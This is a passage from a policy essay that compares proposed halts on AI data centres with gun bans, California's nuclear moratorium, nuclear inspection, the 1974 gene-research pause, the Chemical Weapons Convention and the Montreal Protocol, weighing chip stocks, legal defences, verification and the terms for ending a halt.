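The first row helps explain the disappointing results of the 1994 ban. At a loss of 1% a year, the 25 million exempted magazines would have shrunk to about 22.6 million by 2004. Imports would have brought the total to roughly 27 million, more than Americans had when the ban on new magazines began.

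New supply also matters far more for AI than for guns. According to ATF figures, American manufacturers made 9.8 million guns in 2023 and exported 0.5 million, while importers brought in 5.9 million, for a net addition of about 15 million. The Pantagraph's *Federal appeals court weighs constitutionality of Illinois’ assault weapons ban* reports that lawyers for Illinois told a court in 2023 that the country's 24 million AR-style rifles made up 5% of its guns, which implies a total of about 480 million. Stopping all gun sales for a year would therefore leave Americans with about 3% fewer guns than they would otherwise have. If AI companies' compute would normally grow 2.5-fold in a year, the slowest rate in the earlier delay calculation, stopping all additions for a year would leave them with 60% less. The objection that too many already exist is therefore a fair one to a short freeze on gun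 sales but a poor one to a freeze on chips.

All of this assumes that owners can't replace what wears out. Suppose 15% of an AI company's chips fail each year:

- If the law forbids any replacement, the company has lost half its compute after about four years.
- If it can replace each failed chip with an identical one, its compute stays the same for as long as spares are available.
- If each replacement is twice as fast as the chip it replaces, the company keeps 85% of its compute and adds 30%. Its total grows by 15% a year and doubles in five years, without any new buildings.

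A halt could therefore halve existing compute or let it double over roughly the same period, depending on its rules for replacement parts. The Sanders bill's ban on upgrades would probably rule out faster parts, while New York's order allows them.

Companies often retire chips that still work because newer ones do more with the same electricity. If they couldn't get newer ones, they would run the old ones for longer, and the yearly loss would fall. The stock would then shrink mainly as chips physically failed, so a halt without replacements might take considerably longer than four years to halve it.

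### Files for printed guns

The design files that people use to print guns at home are a closer parallel to published model weights. In 2013 an American group, Defense Distributed, posted files for a mostly plastic pistol called the Liberator. The State Department made the group take them down within days, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times, and copies soon appeared on other websites. Nobody could recall the files after that, just as nobody can recall a model's published weights once other people have copies.

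The Liberator files are useless without a printer, materials, a metal firing pin and ammunition, just as a large model's weights are useless without suitable chips. Even after the government loses control of the files or weights, it can still restrict ammunition or monitor large groups of chips.

Home-made guns have become a policing problem but have not replaced factory-made ones. Police recovered 92,702 of them between 2017 and 2023, according to federal figures reported in The Smoking Gun. Many came from kits or unfinished metal parts, so the figure is a poor measure of printing, and it excludes guns that police never found. American factories made about a hundred times as many guns in 2023 alone. Shooting News Weekly may be right that home production will eventually defeat controls on big manufacturers, but more than a decade after the Liberator, factories still seem to supply most guns.

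Comparing model weights to printable gun designs understates the risk from weights in that each printed gun takes hours to make and arms one person, whereas someone with enough chips can run thousands of copies of a model from a single file. But the comparison overstates how long the risk lasts. A gun design will be about as dangerous in ten years as it is today, while an old model becomes less useful to attackers because software companies can repair the flaws it has learned to exploit, at least in systems whose owners install the updates.

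### When popularity becomes a legal defence

A large stock of guns can also make later restrictions harder to defend in court. On 2 December 2026 the Supreme Court heard challenges to bans on AR-15-style rifles in Connecticut and in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The challengers argue that the Second Amendment protects any weapon in "common use", and the Trump administration agrees. The New Republic's *The Supreme Court Is Closely Divided on AR-15 Bans* traces the phrase to a 2008 ruling on handguns, which drew on a 1939 case.

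Estimates of how common assault weapon ownership is differ widely. Education Week's *Supreme Court Seems Split on Whether Assault Weapons Bans Violate 2nd Amendment* (2026) gives the challengers' figure of about 26 million owners. Illinois had put the number at 6.4 million three years earlier.

The obvious problem with the test is that it favours whoever sells fastest. When a federal appeals court considered Illinois's ban in 2023, Judge Frank Easterbrook asked whether the 1930s law against machine guns had been unconstitutional, since Tommy guns were "especially common in Chicago" at the time. His colleague Diane Wood objected to letting a "popularity contest" decide a constitutional principle, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *Federal appeals court considering Illinois assault weapons ban questions ‘popularity contest’*. The Catholic bishops similarly asked the Supreme Court not to let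 ownership figures alone put a type of weapon beyond regulation, in a brief described in The Dialog's *Supreme Court weighs state, local bans on AR-15-style firearms*.

Several conservative justices also seemed doubtful. Amy Coney Barrett told the challengers' lawyer it was hard to see what a government could ban under his test, as Missoula Current's *Supreme Court appears split over AR-15 ban in gun rights case* reports. The court will probably rule around late June, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Supreme Court to hear arguments over Cook County assault weapons ban*.

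Americans owned about 1.5 million assault weapons when the 1994 ban began and 24 million AR-style rifles by 2023. The two counts use different definitions, but much of the growth must have come after Congress let the ban expire. The guns sold since then are an argument against any new ban. Supporters of a data-centre moratorium could take this as a reason to act early, but also as a warning that a temporary halt may be harder to repeat after it lapses, once more people depend on what companies have built since.

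The legal argument does not carry over to data centres. The Second Amendment protects arms, and no court has found a constitutional right to own AI chips. Chip owners have ordinary property rights, and Montana's Right to Compute Act adds some protection in that state. Published model weights might qualify for free-speech protection, since some American courts have treated computer code as speech. But courts have not settled whether this extends to a file of numbers that no person can read.

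AI also has a much wider range of lawful uses than guns do, so a broad restriction would lose more benefits. Gun researchers have mostly measured harms. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) notes that the evidence on defensive and recreational gun use is much weaker. A similar gap in research on AI limits would be more serious, because the lost benefits could include medical research and much ordinary office work.

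### Guns, chips and weights compared

| | Guns | AI chips | Published weights | Which gun argument it helps or hurts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durability | Decades | Probably a few years of heavy use | Indefinite | Hurts "too many exist already" for chips, helps it for weights |
| Cost of copying | The price of making another gun | Very high, and needs an advanced factory | Almost nothing | Hurts the case for buybacks of weights, since sellers can keep a copy |
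| Number of makers | 20,003 licensed American manufacturers in 2023 | Very few | Few for leading models, but anyone can copy them | Helps the case for checks at the point of sale, most of all for chips |
| Traceability | Serial numbers, but no national register of ordinary guns | Large clusters are easy to find, small ones hard | Nobody can trace an offline copy | Hurts "only law-breakers will keep theirs" for large clusters, helps it for weights |
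| Lawful uses | Self-defence, hunting, sport and policing | Almost any kind of computing | Writing, programming, research and much else | Helps the argument that restrictions burden law-abiding users |
| Legal protection | Second Amendment | Property rights, and state law in Montana | Possibly free speech | Hurts appeals to a right to bear arms |

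## Comparisons with nuclear power, gene research and banned chemicals

Guns are an awkward precedent for a halt because they last for decades. People who argue about data centres also cite nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons. Other halts have covered gene experiments, chemical weapons and the gases that damage the ozone layer. The pause on gene experiments lasted about seven months, while California's halt on new reactors is still in force after 50 years.

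### Seabrook and the end of reactor orders

In a Washington Examiner article, Alex Pfeiffer, a former aide to President Trump, likens opponents of data centres to the Clamshell Alliance, which campaigned against the Seabrook reactor. In 1977 the Alliance demanded an immediate and permanent halt to building nuclear plants. It failed to stop Seabrook, which now supplies nearly 8% of New England's electricity, but Pfeiffer thinks the wider movement won. American utilities ordered more than 40 reactors in 1974, but after 1978 they ordered none for three decades. They abandoned nearly half of the 253 they had ordered. Suppliers and skilled workers dispersed, and when the industry built again at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the project ran years late and billions of dollars over budget.

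However, Congress never imposed a moratorium, so the case is not evidence of what a legal halt does. By Pfeiffer's own dates, the orders stopped before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and he counts 67 cancellations in the decade after it, which leaves roughly 50 at other times. Electricity demand grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis than utilities had forecast, while interest rates and building costs rose. Campaigners probably deserve some of the blame too, because their protests and lawsuits caused delays, which are expensive for a builder with large loans.

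Pfeiffer's point about lost skills is better. A ten-year freeze might well leave the United States short of people who know how to build large data centres. The damage would probably be smaller than in the nuclear industry, because factories and hospitals also use electricians, transformers and chillers. A one-year pause would do little damage.

Railways, by contrast, suggest the danger of building too early. Zweifel-Keegan's *What can history teach us about data center resistance?* cites the historian Richard White, who blames much of the economic damage from America's transcontinental railways on companies that built ahead of demand. The abandoned reactors also fit this pattern. A halt during such a boom could save investors money, but legislators cannot reliably predict whether demand will fall short.

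### California's open-ended condition

In 1976 California's legislature barred new nuclear fission plants until the state's Energy Commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste. It set a similar condition for reprocessing spent fuel. Soon afterwards voters rejected a stricter initiative, which would have made nuclear power's future in the state depend on full compensation for accident victims and a two-thirds vote of the legislature on safety.

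Existing reactors kept running. The law also exempted four reactors that were still under construction, two at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre, as LegiScan's *Bill Text* of a failed repeal bill shows. By a rough calculation from figures in the California Energy Commission's *Nuclear Power Reactors in California* (2020), California had about 1,350 MW of nuclear capacity in operation at the end of 1976. The four exempted reactors added 4,310 MW between 1983 and 1986, so capacity more than quadrupled during the halt. Data centres in Dublin kept growing for the same reason.

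The moratorium did not close any of the older plants either. Sacramento's voters closed Rancho Seco in 1989 after years of trouble, and San Onofre's owners retired its last two reactors in 2013 because new steam generators had worn out early. Diablo Canyon was due to close by 2025, but a 2022 law allows it to run for up to five more years. It produces just under 9% of the electricity generated in the state.

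Compliance with the halt was never in doubt, because nobody can build a nuclear power station in secret, but ending the halt has been difficult. Neither the state commission nor federal regulators have ever found that a proven method of nuclear waste disposal exists, according to the California Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *AB 2647* (2026). Meeting that condition depends on the federal government, which has little reason to act quickly on California's behalf.

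*Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (Christie, 2026), published by the Sierra Club, an environmental group, defends California's nuclear moratorium as common sense. The industry had promised that a solution for waste would come soon and wanted to build in the meantime. Christie counts half a dozen failed attempts in 20 years to get round the law. In April 2026 a committee rejected an exemption for small reactors, and the sponsor of another bill replaced its exemption with a study. That bill became law on 30 September, and the study is due by the start of 2028, according to CalMatters' *AB 2647* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026) attributes part of the pressure to reconsider the moratorium to AI's demand for electricity, so the growth of data centres is now an argument for ending it.

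California's condition for ending its nuclear halt is a technical question that an agency can answer, whereas the conditions in the federal data-centre bill range from job losses to the climate. Either legislature could repeal its halt, but California's experience suggests that repeal is difficult, because supporters of the nuclear law have only had to block each new bill, often in a single committee. The filibuster and the presidential veto would make blocking repeal even easier in Congress. A halt that is hard to end may appeal to people who fear superintelligence, but it should worry those who mainly want fairer electricity rates.

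Utilities challenged the law, arguing that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the moratorium in *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983) because it accepted California's explanation that the purpose was economic, since nobody could know what a reactor would eventually cost without a disposal method. If Congress reserved AI safety for federal regulators, a state that had paused data centres because of electricity and water would therefore probably be in a stronger position than one that had cited superintelligence. Congress could still explicitly override both pauses.

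### Nuclear inspection as a model for chips

Safety advocates are more interested in nuclear weapons than in power stations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, stopped most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. It let the five recognised nuclear powers keep theirs and allowed all members to keep their civilian reactors. Separate agreements between Washington and Moscow helped reduce the world's stock from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no end date, but a country can withdraw, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003.

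*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains how nuclear inspection works. A bomb needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Each country declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then measure the material, compare buildings with their plans and leave cameras running. To find secret sites, they rely on their own analysis and tips from national intelligence services. The agency operates over 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, according to Scher and colleagues, whose draft AI agreement borrows from this system.

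Chips seem suited to similar treatment because they are physical objects that developers need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors count chips by their unique identifiers and watch the entrances of data centres, as American and Soviet inspectors did at missile sites. It says the counting is feasible within a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds checks of a building's design for hidden rooms full of chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the IAEA "a vital role model" and points out that its inspectors uncovered undeclared nuclear work in Iran.

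Baker finds no known major failures in the agency's strongest inspection system, but an earlier version concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection. An AI agreement that counted only the chips in registered data centres could fail in the same way. But Baker also finds that every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one, so countries could begin with limited AI inspections and extend them later.

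In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, set out the limits of the comparison. They agree that both technologies depend on scarce physical inputs, but see three important differences:

- A power station can operate without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors can look for those steps. No such step separates harmless AI from dangerous AI, and a model that helps to design medicines might also help to make a nerve poison.
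- Moving reactors or centrifuges across a border is hard to hide, whereas anyone can copy a published model.
- Private companies dominate AI. In 2023 they produced 51 notable models and governments produced two.

The first difference is the most serious, because an inspector who finds 10,000 chips still has to work out what they are doing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the related point that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements any trained expert can check, while nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system will cause harm. Enriching uranium also scatters particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and Baker knows of no obvious equivalent for AI. The second difference concerns finished models, which a limit on chips could not recall anyway. The third matters less for leading models, since few companies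 can afford the equipment.

Engineers could build meters into chips to record how many operations they perform. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites estimates that these meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers scattered across continents. If that method keeps improving, Ansari thinks large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade. The meters might therefore come into wide use only shortly before developers learn to avoid them.

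Klyman and Piliero would rather limit how countries behave than what they own. They cite an American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which restricted how ships and aircraft could manoeuvre near each other and required warnings of dangerous exercises. Governments could similarly warn one another before large training runs. Such promises would be easier to negotiate than a limit on chips, but countries could also break them more easily.

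### The gene-splicing pause of 1974

In July 1974 a group of scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments. Researchers had recently learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, and the group feared that someone might accidentally create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from cancer-causing viruses. The pause covered only the experiments that worried them most. Laboratories kept their existing organisms and methods, and most other genetic research continued.

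No inspector checked whether scientists observed the pause, but they seem to have done so. The field was small, and a researcher who ignored the pause would have struggled to publish the results or face the colleagues who reviewed grant applications. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk, including sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, issued detailed rules in June 1976 and relaxed them a few years later, as the danger began to seem smaller than feared.

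The pause lasted about seven months, and the formal rules took nearly two years. The 2023 letter requested a similar six-month pause in AI training, but no company stopped. Most of Berg's group did the experiments themselves, and almost nobody was making money from the technique yet. The 2023 letter mostly asked other people to stop work their companies depended on. The AI employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 are closer to Berg's position, but they do not control their employers' budgets.

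A less famous episode in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is closer to a town's pause on data centres. In July 1976 the city council halted the riskier gene experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a board of residents, most of them without scientific training, to decide whether the federal rules were strict enough. In February 1977 the council adopted the few extra safeguards the board had recommended and let the work resume. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the pause evidently did no lasting harm. It helped that the board had only one question to answer and that federal officials had already written most of the rules.

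### Chemical weapons and ozone-depleting gases

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, went further than any of these halts. It banned new production and made governments destroy the weapons they already had, according to Chemistry World's *World’s declared stockpiles of chemical weapons destroyed as US finishes the job*. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) says it kept inspectors at the destruction plants around the clock, with closed-circuit television and access to the records.

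The United States destroyed the world's last declared chemical weapon on 7 July 2023 in Kentucky, as the OPCW (2023) confirmed. Shortly before, VOA reported that countries had destroyed 72,118 tons and had about 127 tons left. Destruction took 26 years and overran the treaty's deadlines by more than a decade.

The Journal notes that some countries may still have undeclared reserves of chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and promised to give up its chemical weapons, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used the nerve agent sarin in 2017.

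The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that governments can eliminate a large stockpile when they want to. It is a weak precedent for shutting down data centres, though, because the weapons had no peaceful use and most owners no longer wanted them. Chips would be much easier to destroy than nerve gas, but they are worth hundreds of billions of dollars and hundreds of millions of people use them.

Governments phased out ozone-depleting gases gradually. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and the world used roughly 1.1 million tonnes of them in 1986. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, first required countries to cut production in stages by set dates. Later amendments required rich countries to stop nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with exceptions for uses such as asthma inhalers.

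People could keep their old refrigerators, and mechanics could refill them with recycled gas. The stock shrank as the machines wore out and leaked. Letting owners keep their machines spared them a large expense but delayed the benefit. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica only in the 2060s.

Under the Montreal Protocol, countries report their production of ozone-depleting chemicals and restrict trade in them with countries outside the treaty. Independent scientists also measure these gases in the air, a check that could not detect secret AI training. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there acted.

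Of these cases, the Montreal Protocol treated existing equipment most like a construction freeze would. But old refrigerators don't improve, so a freeze that let data-centre owners install faster chips would be much less effective than the protocol was.

### Conditions that recur where halts held

Four conditions appear repeatedly in these cases, though few of the halts met all of them:

| Halt | Producers | Detecting a breach | Substitutes | Terms for ending |
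|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reactors in California | A few utilities | Easy | Gas, imported power and later solar | Set by law but never met |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Few countries can make bomb material | Hard at secret sites | Protection by allies | None, but countries may withdraw |
| Gene experiments | A small group of laboratories | Mostly through colleagues | Safer experiments | A meeting within months |
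| Chemical weapons | A handful of governments | Easy at declared sites | Other weapons | Permanent ban, with deadlines for destruction |
| Ozone-depleting gases | A limited number of chemical companies | Possible from air samples | Other refrigerants | Permanent ban, with dated cuts |

Five well-known cases cannot prove that any condition is essential. The gene pause held with almost no outside checking, and California's halt has lasted partly because the terms for ending it did not work. Still, the conditions are a reasonable test for a data-centre moratorium.

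AI data centres currently meet the first condition well. Four companies do much of the building, and Ansari notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, and that only Samsung and Intel also made chips at that level in 2023. This advantage may not last if China's chipmakers catch up.

They also meet the second as far as construction is concerned, though not for the work that the chips do inside.

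The main difficulty with comparing data centres to banned chemicals is substitutes. Manufacturers could give up CFCs because other gases cooled refrigerators without destroying ozone, and DuPont, the largest producer, came to support a phase-out. Some of the replacements turned out to warm the climate, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too. Data centres have similar substitutes if the concern is electricity bills or water, such as sites with their own clean power and cooling that uses less water. But for someone worried about superintelligence, the obvious substitutes are better algorithms, faster chips in old buildings and data centres abroad. All of these could lead to the same danger, so the public would not necessarily be safer.

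The 2026 measures differ most in how they would end. New York's order stays in force until regulators finish their standards, much as Cambridge's council waited for its board. The federal bill resembles California's nuclear law, but its conditions are more numerous and vaguer. Its sponsors could borrow from the Montreal Protocol, whose members regularly review the scientific evidence and adjust the timetable. Requiring Congress to vote on a fixed date on whether to continue the freeze would serve a similar purpose.
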